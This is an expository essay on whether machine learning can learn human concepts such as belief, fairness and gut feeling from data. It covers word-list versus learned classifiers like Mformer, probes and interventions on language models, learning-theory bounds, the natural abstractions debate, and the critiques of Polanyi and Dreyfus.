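# Can machine learning acquire human concepts such as belief, fairness and gut feeling from data alone?

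## What it means for a machine to learn a concept

People apply concepts such as belief, fairness and gut feeling quickly and with some confidence, though hardly anyone can state the rule they are using. When two children share a cake and one takes the larger piece, a third child calls it unfair at once. If asked for the rule, she will probably say that shares should be equal. But the child who baked the cake seems to deserve more, and so does the one who missed lunch, and soon these exceptions need exceptions too. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that someone wrote, so it might be able to learn the concept of fairness from enough cases even if nobody can write down the rule.

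People disagree about whether machine learning can acquire concepts such as belief, fairness and gut feeling from data alone. Some hold that these concepts are only complicated, so enough data will be sufficient. Others think that some part of them cannot be learned from data at all. Still others expect learning to succeed only where designers build in some structure first.

A concept here is whatever lets a person or a system sort cases, draw inferences and make predictions under one heading, such as "unfair". This does not require a definition. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) recounts how psychologists began with rules and definitions, until Ludwig Wittgenstein, Eleanor Rosch and others showed between the 1950s and the 1970s that natural categories lack consistent defining features. Rosch proposed that people compare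 a new case with a prototype, a bundle of characteristic features, any one of which may be missing. A rival theory is that they compare it with many remembered instances. Under both theories, people are normally unable to give the rule for a concept, whether "dog" or "unfair", so their inability to give one for fairness does not by itself show that a machine cannot learn it.

### Hand-coded and learned features

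Suppose a firm receives thousands of complaints and wants a program to mark each one as being about unfairness or not. A feature is any property of the input that the program uses to reach its output. In the first version a person picks the features. She decides, say, that two things matter: whether the complaint contains a word from her list ("fair", "unfair", "unjust", "cheat"), and whether it compares one thing with another, which the program checks by looking for words like "than". These are hand-coded features: a person chose and defined them before training. Write x for a complaint and φ(x) for the pair of numbers recording its features, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The program computes

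score(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x)

and marks the complaint if the score passes a threshold. Training touches only the weights w, shifting them until the scores fit labels that people have already given to a set of complaints. Most applications of machine learning traditionally had this shape, according to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023): a linear model on top of features that people engineered.

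Suppose training produces weights of 2 and 1, with a threshold of 1.5. "It is unfair that night staff earn less than day staff" scores 3, and the program correctly marks it. "The county fair was noisier than last year" also scores 3, so the program wrongly marks it too. "I trained her, and now she is my manager" scores 0, so the program misses it, though most readers would recognize the grievance. More labelled examples will not fix this, because the first two complaints have the same φ and so get the same score whatever w is.

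Researchers who study moral language have built real versions of this program. Most work within moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and they count words from expert lists. One such list, described in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), puts "fairness", "justice" and "equality" in one category and "cheat", "unjust" and "unequal" in another. The paper notes that neither category correlated significantly with the fairness foundation. *MFTCXplain* (2025) points out that openly moral words are uncommon in everyday talk, which may be part of the reason. The experts also disagree about which words belong. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared three standard lists and found that the two older ones share only 281 words,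 under half of the shorter list. One list filed "father" under authority and "mother" under care.

Bennett and Gobet raise a different objection, about a program that relied on a database linking "dog" to legs, guarding property and wolves. If nobody entered that dogs can sleep under things, the program cannot interpret a sentence about an animal asleep under a radiator. If it does succeed, the credit may belong to the people who wrote the entries rather than to the program. This objection is nearly decisive for whether a machine can acquire a concept, because a designer who supplies the right features has already supplied much of the concept.

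In the second version of the complaint program, φ is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training now adjusts w and the parameters inside φ together. For each labelled complaint, the program computes its error, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces it. The properties φ comes to respond to are learned features, which nobody specified and which form because they reduce error. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) defines deep learning as discovering several levels of such features, with higher levels representing more abstract aspects of the data.

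Nguyen and colleagues ran nearly this comparison, testing three word lists against a trained network called Mformer. They took 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled by moral foundation, trained Mformer on nine tenths of them and tested each method on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For fairness, the word lists scored 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, while Mformer scored about 0.84. Mformer gave a fairness score of 0.99 to a complaint that the same money was taxed when someone earned it, gave it away and spent it, although the comment contains none of the obvious fairness words.

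The gap slightly overstates the advantage of learned features, because the team did not fit the word lists' weights to the labels. They got 0.76 when they simply averaged ready-made number codes for all the words in a text, ignoring word order, and fitted only w. So a good part of the gain came from using the data to weight the whole vocabulary, and the rest from a network that responds to words in context. Mformer also relied on human judgement, since people supplied every label. These annotators agreed only moderately, and the team counted a text as being about fairness if even one of them thought so. "From data alone" can therefore mean that nobody specified the features, but hardly that the model learned without anyone's sense of fairness.

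### Language models, probes and interventions

Many of the experiments on belief and fairness use language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. The procedure resembles the second complaint program, except that people don't have to add labels because the text itself supplies them. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually followed. Developers repeat this over a very large amount of text. They usually add post-training, which is further training on ratings and examples from people or machines, to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

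*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the basic argument for why learning to predict the next word should produce something like a concept. A network predicts better if it can tell passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, so training favours an internal feature that makes this distinction, and the feature has to respond to every way of describing the bridge. The same should hold for unfairness, because the likely continuations of "she got twice his pay for the same shift, so he" depend on whether the arrangement counts as unfair or merely unusual. The paper also acknowledges that a network will never learn a distinction that never helps prediction.

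To find such a feature, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. They might give a language model a thousand complaints, each labelled as being about unfairness or not, and record the few thousand numbers that one of its layers produces for each complaint. They then fit weights that predict the label from those numbers. The formula is again w·φ(x), but φ is now the language model, which stays unchanged. The fitted w defines a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe classes a complaint as being about unfairness if its activity lies far enough along that direction. If the probe also works on new complaints, the layer's activity contains information about unfairness, but the model may not use that information.

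In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz describe one by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. When the team set the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of fairness in 14 models and tested whether it affected their answers. They averaged each model's activity over short scenarios about fairness and subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a "fairness" direction, which they then tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models that had not yet had post-training, this method separated all five moral foundations, including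 fairness, though sometimes only weakly, as the team's threshold for separation was an AUC of just 0.55. Adding a foundation's direction to a model's activity shifted its answers on a moral questionnaire, and in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation the shift grew roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is good evidence that the directions affect the models' answers. But the questionnaire measures how strongly a respondent endorses fairness, not whether it can tell a fair division from an unfair one. The team had also picked the layer that responded best in each model.

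### Four things "has learned the concept" can mean

Much of the quarrel over whether machines learn human concepts comes from sliding between four claims.

In the weakest sense, a machine has learned a concept when its verdicts match people's on cases like those it trained on. Mformer's score of 0.84 is a result of this kind. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) observes that moral classifiers generally do well by this measure when there is enough training text and the new text resembles it.

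Generalisation also requires the verdicts to match on unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned what "unfair" means from quarrels over cake can apply it to a rigged election. Without further training, Mformer scored between 0.81 and 0.86 across the five foundations on arguments from debate sites, and between 0.65 and 0.75 on a collection of moral rules of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues blame noisy labels for the lower figures, and they may be right. One of the supposed errors was a high fairness score for the statement that fighting in an unjust war is wrong, which the annotators had not labelled as concerning fairness, and it is not obvious whether Mformer or the annotators were mistaken. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) later found in *MoVa* that a general-purpose language model, simply asked to do the labelling, generalised to new kinds of text better than purpose-trained classifiers, although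 Mformer stayed ahead on familiar text. The language model also did better when asked about all five foundations together than one at a time, perhaps because part of knowing what counts as unfair is knowing what counts as cruel or disloyal instead.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why generalisation is hard to test. It treats an understanding of a concept as a function f that sorts every possible case by whether it falls under the concept, and calls the correct function f\*. An exam checks f on a handful of cases. This works for people because human misunderstandings are few and patterned, so anyone who passes a well-designed exam almost certainly has f\*. A machine might go wrong in ways no person would, and then it can pass the same exam with an f that differs from f\* on other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven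 models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Yet even when models had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged over a quarter of the examples they were given and failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the reasoning about exams does not depend on them.

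Another sense of learning a concept is internal use, in which some state inside the machine carries the concept and drives the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The paper's example is a small circuit that compares two faces. One part of the circuit registers whether the expressions are the same. Forcing that part to register "different" when both faces are smiling makes the circuit's final answer wrong in the expected way. A probe addresses the first condition and an intervention addresses the second. The third is more contentious, because someone has to say what the state is supposed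 to track before calling any of its activity an error.

The strongest claim is full possession, which means that the machine has the concept as a person does, with whatever experience that involves. Philosophers disagree about how much this adds to internal use. Some hold that a state's meaning is just the role it plays in a system, so full possession adds little except perhaps feeling. Others would say that a machine that has never wanted a share of anything cannot mean by "unfair" what a slighted child means.

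Both enthusiasts and critics can slide from one sense of learning a concept to another. An enthusiast shows that a network agrees with human labels and concludes that it understands fairness. A critic points out that the network has never been cheated and concludes that it cannot recognise cheating, but whether it can is a question of agreement and generalisation, which anyone can test. Yu and colleagues conclude from their directions and interventions that the models are "not merely stochastic parrots", meaning that they do more than recombine phrases. A reader can accept this as a finding that the models use a concept internally and still doubt that they fully possess it.

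### Why belief, fairness and gut feeling

These three concepts strain the four claims in different places.

A belief is a hidden state that one person attributes to another. Because a belief can be false, an observer may have to predict behaviour from what a person believes rather than from the facts. For example, a man who thinks his keys are in the drawer will look there even if his wife has moved them. Psychologists use such situations in a standard test called the false-belief task. The prediction is easy to check because an observer can see whether the man opens the drawer.

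Fairness is evaluative, so people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether a division is fair. The annotators of the Reddit comments in Mformer's training data used two labels, equality (the same outcome for everyone) and proportionality (reward in line with merit), which Nguyen and colleagues merged into one. Equal pay for unequal work satisfies the first but violates the second. Mathematicians have more than one exact definition of a fair division, and choosing between them raises the same disagreement. It is therefore unclear what it means for a machine to agree with people about fairness until someone specifies which people.

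"Gut feeling" means both a judgement reached without stated reasons and the bodily sensation that often comes with it. A nurse might look at a patient with normal readings and be sure that something is wrong. She is drawing on what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which shows in what she does but which she cannot fully put into words. A language model that reads this story and says she had a gut feeling has applied the concept, even if it could not help care for patients. A network trained only on patients' records and outcomes might flag the same patient without giving reasons. It would then have made the same judgement as the nurse, but it could not classify anything as a gut feeling. Neither ability settles whether a system feels anything like the tightening in the nurse's stomach.

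## The case that these concepts are complex and learnable

People who expect machines to learn concepts such as belief, fairness and gut feeling usually begin with the fact that people learn them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People acquire these concepts from a finite amount of experience.
2. Brains are physical systems, so some physical process is enough to acquire them.
3. When people cannot state the rule behind a concept, that shows only that the rule is long, or spread over many small influences. It does not show that there is no rule.
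4. Learning systems can fit regularities that nobody can write down.
5. So these concepts are complex, but they are not beyond science, and a machine could learn them.

Few people in this debate deny that children learn or that brains are physical. A child who learns what "unfair" means shows that a physical system can learn the concept. But she also has a brain shaped by evolution, a body that gets hungry, and wants of her own, so her learning doesn't show that examples would be enough for a system without these. The argument therefore depends mostly on what follows from people's inability to state a rule for such concepts, and on how much learning systems can pick up from examples.

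### What children learn without instruction

Some psychologists used to explain children's rapid progress by inborn modules, mental machinery specialised for one job such as grammar or morality. The main argument for a language module was that children hear too little language, and get too little teaching, to account for what they can soon say. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks this underrates both the evidence children get and their ability to learn from it. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he points out that infants watch and listen for many months, form expectations, and revise them when surprised. In their first weeks they begin to separate speech from other sounds. By nine months they can tell from someone's behaviour what she is trying to do. Later they grasp that other people may want different things, then that others may believe different things, and later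 still that others may hold false beliefs or hide their emotions.

Children also show a sense of fairness early. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will question an adult's rule if they think it unfair or unduly harmful, and give that as their reason. They will also share their gains from a joint activity to make up for an unfair distribution by someone in authority. Since adults in many societies give children little direct instruction, Railton infers that children work out ethics mostly from experience.

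Someone who believes in modules would also predict early competence with little teaching, so these findings do not settle the question. Railton's evidence from brain imaging bears on it more directly. Moral judgement relies heavily on the brain's default network, a set of regions that people also use to remember, to imagine possible futures and to infer what others are thinking. If morality had its own module, one might expect it to have its own region. Railton warns that it is too early for a definitive picture, and a shared network in adults could still have some inborn structure.

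Railton's discussion of intuition bears more directly on rules that nobody can state. He uses "intuition" to mean a judgement that comes quickly and feels compelling, although the person has little insight into how she reached it. His main example is the trolley problem, which he put to his students at the University of Michigan over several years. About 80% approved of diverting a runaway trolley from five workers onto a side track where it would kill one. About 75% rejected pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five.

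Philosophers have looked for the rule behind this difference since the 1970s. One possibility is that pushing the man uses him as a means, while the death on the side track is only a side effect. But about 80% of the students still approved of diverting the trolley when the side track looped back to the main line, so that only hitting the man there would stop it. Another possibility is that people recoil from using muscular force on someone. To test this, Railton described a bystander who lures a distant man onto the track by beckoning to him. Between 60% and 70% of the students rejected this too. Yet 70% to 90% approved of waving five workers off the track, even though the same wave would lure another man to his death.

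Railton then asked the students whether they would trust a roommate less for having done each of these things. Most said they would trust a roommate less for pushing, and the answers for beckoning were almost the same. The most common answer for waving, and for diverting the trolley on either kind of track, was that their trust would not change. He hypothesizes that people have learned a model of how others behave and use it, without noticing, to ask what kind of person would do such a thing.

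Railton acknowledges that these polls are "hardly controlled experiments". The students might trust the pusher less because they already thought pushing was wrong, in which case trust would not explain their judgement. But the example supports the claim that people can follow a stable pattern without being able to state it. Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Polanyi saw such unspoken skill as a limit on what formal rules can capture, whereas Railton sees it as a reason to have machines learn ethics. He argues that nobody knows which principles to program in, and that even an agreed principle would not settle what counts as a harm or when a promise no longer binds.

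### How many examples a long rule needs

A standard result in learning theory shows why a complex rule need not be an unlearnable one. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all m labelled examples it has received. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ the highest acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. The examples are sufficient if

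m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules in the set. The proof is short. A bad rule, with an error rate above ε, agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

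For example, a rule might need 10,000 bits to write down, which is about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. There are 2^10,000 possible rules of that length. That number has more than 3,000 digits, but its natural logarithm is only about 6,931. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then ln(1/δ) is about 3, and m is 20 × 6,934, or about 139,000. With that many labelled cases, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95% of the time.

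The number of examples needed to learn a rule grows in proportion to the rule's length, even though the number of possible rules grows exponentially. A rule of a million bits, roughly the length of a short book, would need about 13.9 million labelled examples. That is a lot of labelling, but the rule's length alone does not make it unlearnable.

The bound does not provide a way to find the rule. No computer could check 2^10,000 rules one at a time, so neural networks adjust their parameters gradually, with no general guarantee of success. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that even with extensive data, deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them. Newton's laws are short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular method to learn. The bound can also greatly overestimate how many examples are needed. For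 a network with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, it gives about 22 billion examples, but researchers routinely train such networks on far fewer.

The bound also depends on three assumptions: that the labels are consistent with a single rule, that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, and that the correct rule is among those the learner can consider. Belief, fairness and gut feeling each give reason to question a different assumption.

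Labels for fairness can conflict. If one annotator calls equal pay for unequal work fair and another calls it unfair, no rule agrees with both. By a related bound, (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples, about 1.4 million here, give at least a 95% chance that every rule's error rate on the training data is within 0.05 of its true error rate. The learner can then choose the rule that disagrees least with the annotators. So by these bounds, learning is still possible when annotators disagree, but it takes about ten times as many examples. However, this rule predicts what this group of annotators tends to say, and another group might have led to a different rule.

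The labels for belief are fairly clean, since people seldom disagree about where a man will look for keys that his wife moved while he was out. But new cases may not resemble the old ones. People can have false beliefs about anything, for any number of reasons, and someone who has the concept can handle a combination of belief and reason that she has never seen. A learner might be right about 95% of stories like those in its training data and still go wrong when the man was watching through a security camera as his wife moved the keys.

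Gut feeling may not satisfy the assumption that the correct rule is available to the learner. An experienced nurse may be responding to the colour of a patient's skin or a slight change in his voice. If the records contain only temperature, pulse and blood pressure, no rule based on them will reproduce her judgement, however many patients they cover. Better records might solve this problem, but they would not help with the bodily sensation of a gut feeling. The bound does not apply to that sensation because it is not a way of sorting cases.

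### From designed features to learned ones

Engineers have already dealt with several tasks that people do easily but cannot explain, such as recognising objects in photographs. Until about 2012, most vision programs relied on features that researchers had designed. One popular set, called SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. The programs learned only how to weight these features, much as the first complaint program weighted a word list. In 2012, a neural network that learned its own features won ImageNet, the field's main competition. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Most of the field soon switched to learned features.

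In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others relied more on statistics and computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing as a whole. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Pereira and two colleagues urged researchers to stop aiming for elegant theories and "embrace complexity". English shows why this might be good advice. An informal grammar of the language can run to more than 1,700 pages and still be incomplete, yet children learn to speak it fluently without reading a grammar book.

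Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and reward, argues from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building in what researchers know about a task helps for a while, but that progress then stalls and general methods that can use more computation do better. He thinks this is because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concludes that designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity and leave those methods to find the contents.

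Sutton's argument is close to the view that human concepts are complicated but learnable, although his examples do not all support it equally well. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, so its win shows the power of computation, but it involved little learning. Speech and vision are better precedents, because people recognise words and objects without knowing how they do it. But people often disagree about what is fair, whereas they nearly always agree about which word someone said or whether a photograph contains a cat.

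The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human contribution had only moved elsewhere. He observes that the designers of successful vision networks built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network's structure, assemble its training data and put what they know into the labels. Leaving something out can cause errors. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which Brooks blames on its lack of colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface as red under different lighting. He adds that a machine may need billions of examples to learn what a person can learn from a handful.

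Brooks is right about the labels, as Mformer's dependence on human annotators shows, although language models can learn from text without any human labels. The built-in assumption about position seems less damaging, because designing a network on the assumption that objects can appear anywhere gives it no information about what makes something a cat or what makes something unfair.

Rothschild still gives people a good deal of credit, arguing that the recent successes depended on finding ways to recast very different problems so that a system can compare its guesses with a target. For image generation, for example, researchers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. This took ingenuity, but it did not require anyone to analyse the concepts the networks learned. The larger human contribution to a language model is the text itself, written by people who already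 have the concept of fairness.

### How much structure a learner may start with

A system that learns from data can start with some built-in structure. A system with no structure, like a slab of rock, would learn nothing from any amount of experience. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that nearly all influential empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, have accepted this, although their critics often overlook it. His *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) defends what he calls origin empiricism, the view that concepts come from experience even though the faculties that produce them may be inborn. On this reading, when John Locke compared the newborn mind to a blank slate, he meant that it had no ideas yet, and he took for granted that it had memory and the ability to combine and compare ideas.

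Buckner's own version, the Transformation Principle, holds that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". A domain-general mechanism works on many kinds of input, as memory does in storing any experience, whereas an inborn prey detector that responds only to flies is domain-specific. Convolution, the technique that lets vision networks recognise an object anywhere in a picture, applies the same small set of calculations to every part of the input. The psychologist Gary Marcus cites it as inborn knowledge that empiricists have no right to use. Buckner answers that convolution contains no concept of any particular object and also works on non-spatial data with similar mathematical patterns.

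By this standard, a machine would still count as learning fairness from experience if its designers gave it a memory and a general way of comparing cases, but not if they gave it a ready-made category of "merit" or a rule for dividing goods. Railton similarly suggests that infants need to start with curiosity and a readiness to trust their senses and the people around them, and can acquire much of the rest through general learning.

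Buckner reads the bitter lesson in the same moderate way. He takes it to mean that designers should prefer structures that turn more computation into better performance, whereas some of Sutton's readers conclude that only data and computation matter. He also proposes to test the old dispute between empiricists and nativists by experiment. Nativists think that people are born with many specialised concepts or learning systems. Researchers could build some machines with hand-programmed knowledge and others with general learning abilities, then compare them. So far, the machines that learn have done better. Cyc, the longest-running attempt to write down human knowledge as explicit rules, is now used for more modest jobs such as database translation.

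Such a contest can show which machines work but not how people learn. Rothschild makes this point about deep learning in general. The same learning method now succeeds at language, vision and strategy games, so nativists can no longer argue that concepts must be inborn because no general mechanism is powerful enough to learn them. But children might have both a general mechanism and inborn expectations about particular subjects. Developmental psychologists have evidence for such expectations about numbers, space and agents, and those about agents could well contribute to a child's concept of belief.

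### Predicting people

Photographs of cats can be labelled "cat", but most text has no label for whether the events it describes are fair. Beckmann and Queloz argued that training on text favours any distinction that helps predict the next word. This should favour concepts about people more than most, because so much of what people write is about people.

The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that, for a model that has to predict the whole internet, "betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness" are like "tree". Trees come up in many contexts, and knowing that something is a tree helps to predict much else about it. Values such as honour and kindness are likewise the subject, or the subtext, of a large share of human conversation. The post asks sceptics what simpler set of concepts could predict people as well. It accepts that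 fairness is not well defined and claims only that a model would learn it in the same fuzzy way that people do.

A concept such as betrayal can reduce the number of connections a model has to learn. Suppose the training text describes 1,000 kinds of betrayal, from a leaked secret to a broken treaty, and each makes the same 50 reactions more likely, such as anger, a lawsuit or a demand for an apology. A model that learned every connection separately would need 50,000. If all 1,000 events activated one internal feature, and that feature raised the probability of all 50 reactions, the model would need only 1,050. The feature would also help the model predict reactions to a kind of betrayal it had never encountered, as long as something in the description activated the feature.

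The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a more general account in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins with a case where prediction does not lead to concepts. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees did, but it would need no concept of a tree. Real systems cannot keep track of that much detail, so they have to summarise. Most details about a tree, such as the positions of its molecules, make no noticeable difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between wipe out their effects. Write X for all the details of the tree, Y for something distant and f(X) for a summary. The summary is good enough if

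P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that someone who knows the summary could not predict Y any better by learning the remaining details. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it provides such a summary for distant things in general, without depending much on which ones a person picks. His hypothesis is that a wide range of systems trained to predict the world will end up using these abstractions. As evidence, he points out that networks with different designs and training data have developed simple internal features for trees.

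Human values are less straightforward, because they are properties of people rather than separate objects. Wentworth compares them to the branching pattern of a tree, which is part of the information that the concept "tree" summarises. His personal estimate is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will form a simple internal representation of human values. He says that much of his doubt concerns how to think about properties of this kind. Even if a system had such a representation, he gives only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would lead it to act on those values.

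Fairness may not pass his test as a single concept. Suppose X is everything about a pay dispute and Y is what the staff do next month. Once an observer knows that the staff think the arrangement is unfair, the wording of the announcement may add little to a prediction of Y. But whether they object to unequal pay for equal work or to equal pay for unequal work could add a great deal, since these complaints lead to different demands. A good predictor might therefore form several narrower features instead of one that matches the English word.

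Kaj Sotala proposed an earlier version of the hypothesis in *Concept Safety* (2015). He suggested that, for a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which both people and machines would tend to find. In the discussion that followed, he acknowledged that this assumes that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He doubted that the first assumption was literally true. He thought the second depended on the subject, since people combine sight and touch almost optimally but probably do not represent abstract mathematics in the best way.

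Another participant, jacob_cannell, replied that brains and machines do converge in vision. The first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first layer of most vision networks use similar filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. Sotala countered that people seem to have a specialised capacity for understanding other people, which is impaired to varying degrees in people on the autistic spectrum. Cannell thought that ordinary learning could produce such specialised abilities. Any system can find edges in an image, so agreement about edges is weak evidence that brains and machines will also agree about hidden mental states such as belief.

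The best-known doubts about natural abstractions concern values. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about advanced AI, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at perhaps 10–20%. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, so a machine for which nothing takes effort might lack the concept. He considers human values heavily reflective too.

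Several people disagreed with him. Lucius Bushnaq argued that a system predicting people would need to represent the values they profess, including those they fail to live up to, because people use these values to understand themselves, which affects what they do. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. Martin Randall questioned whether reflective concepts are a distinct group. Another commenter had listed marriage as a concept that is not reflective, but Randall pointed out that a Catholic priest might say a couple whose marriage the Church had annulled were never married, while Randall himself would say they were.

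Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against language models than against a system that learns from cameras or by trial and error. A language model may not experience effort itself, but people often write about what they find easy or difficult, and a model that could not tell the difference would predict their words badly. A related objection is that the world contains no single correct morality for every learner to find. That would be a serious problem for a system that had to decide what was right, but a system that predicts people needs only the concepts they use when they argue about right and wrong.

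Gut feeling is probably the most reflective of the three concepts, because it describes how a judgement comes to the person who makes it. A language model can learn when people say they have a gut feeling, what they usually do about it and how often they regret it. The argument from prediction does not imply that the model's own processing divides into gut feelings and reasoned judgements.

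## The case that they are out of reach of data

Philosophers have different doubts about whether a machine could learn what "unfair" means. Some think nobody can state such a concept as a set of rules, some think no system could learn it from data, and others think science could never explain it. People often move from the claim about rules to the claim about learning, and then to the claim about science, but each can be true without the others.

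People can't state the rule they use to recognise a friend's face, yet networks learn to recognise faces from photographs. By contrast, an encryption procedure can be public except for a short key, but nobody knows a practical way to learn to decrypt messages from examples. Children learn to tell when someone is in pain, although no one has explained how a brain produces pain.

### Knowing more than one can tell

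The best-known source for the claim about rules is Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that he knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot tell how he keeps his balance. He later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

A rule for balancing on a bicycle does exist, and Polanyi himself had worked it out in an earlier book. A cyclist who starts to tip has to steer into a curve on that side, and the curve that holds her up has the radius

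r = v²/(g tan θ)

where v is her speed, θ is the angle of her lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, r is about 29 metres. At twice the speed it is about 117 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright. So the example shows that someone can have a skill without being able to state the rule behind it, which is weaker than saying that nobody could state it.

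People are completely unaware of some of their tacit knowledge. Polanyi describes experiments by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. They could not have told anyone what they were doing, but they learned it only from whether the noise stopped. If anything, this is tacit knowledge that a learner can get from data.

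Polanyi applied the same idea to scientists' hunches and informed guesses. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that "passions" motivate these hunches and that people cannot always put them in formal terms. Such hunches are close to gut feelings, and a machine might lack the passions behind them. But scientists get better at guessing with experience, and Polanyi's point about formal terms doesn't show that a machine could not do the same.

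In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer can automate bookkeeping because she can write down every step, but she can't automate persuading a customer, because the people who do it well can't tell her how. Autor therefore expected people to keep doing much skilled work and much manual work, and he doubted that machine learning would soon change this.

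By 2022 Autor had changed his mind. He used the example of defining a chair. A rule that requires four legs and a back excludes stools, while a looser rule lets in tables. Something is presumably a chair because it suits sitting, but "suits sitting" is just as hard to define. A network trained on labelled photographs can pick out chairs anyway. Autor concluded that the paradox had reversed, since computers can now acquire tacit knowledge but can rarely put it into words for people. In his later view, tacit knowledge limits what people can program by hand and may limit what they can explain, but it does not limit what a machine can learn.

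### Skill, bodies and generalisation

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s, when most programs worked by applying explicit rules to stored facts. He thought human skill worked differently. A novice driver may follow rules, but an expert sizes up the situation and responds, usually without considering alternatives. Rules cannot replace this ability, because someone has to judge when a rule applies. A second rule about when to apply the first would need judgement too, so at some point people must simply know what to do.

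Dreyfus held that this know-how depends on people's bodies, goals and culture, which shape what they notice. One of his examples is the distance people keep when they talk. Hardly anyone teaches children the right distance, and adults adjust it without thinking for a noisy room or a close friend. Likewise, people quarrelling over cake consider who baked it but never the colour of the plates. A programmer could never finish listing everything that is irrelevant to fairness.

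All this supports the claim about rules, which is why Dreyfus welcomed neural networks when they revived in the 1980s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that a network might learn a skill from examples even if nobody could write down a theory of it. But the brothers doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples can be continued in many ways, and the way that counts as right is the one people find natural. A network restricted to responses its designers have already approved displays their intelligence in that setting, but lacks the common sense to cope with other settings. The brothers thought that to generalise like a person without such help, a network might have to have human needs, desires and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt as a human body can.

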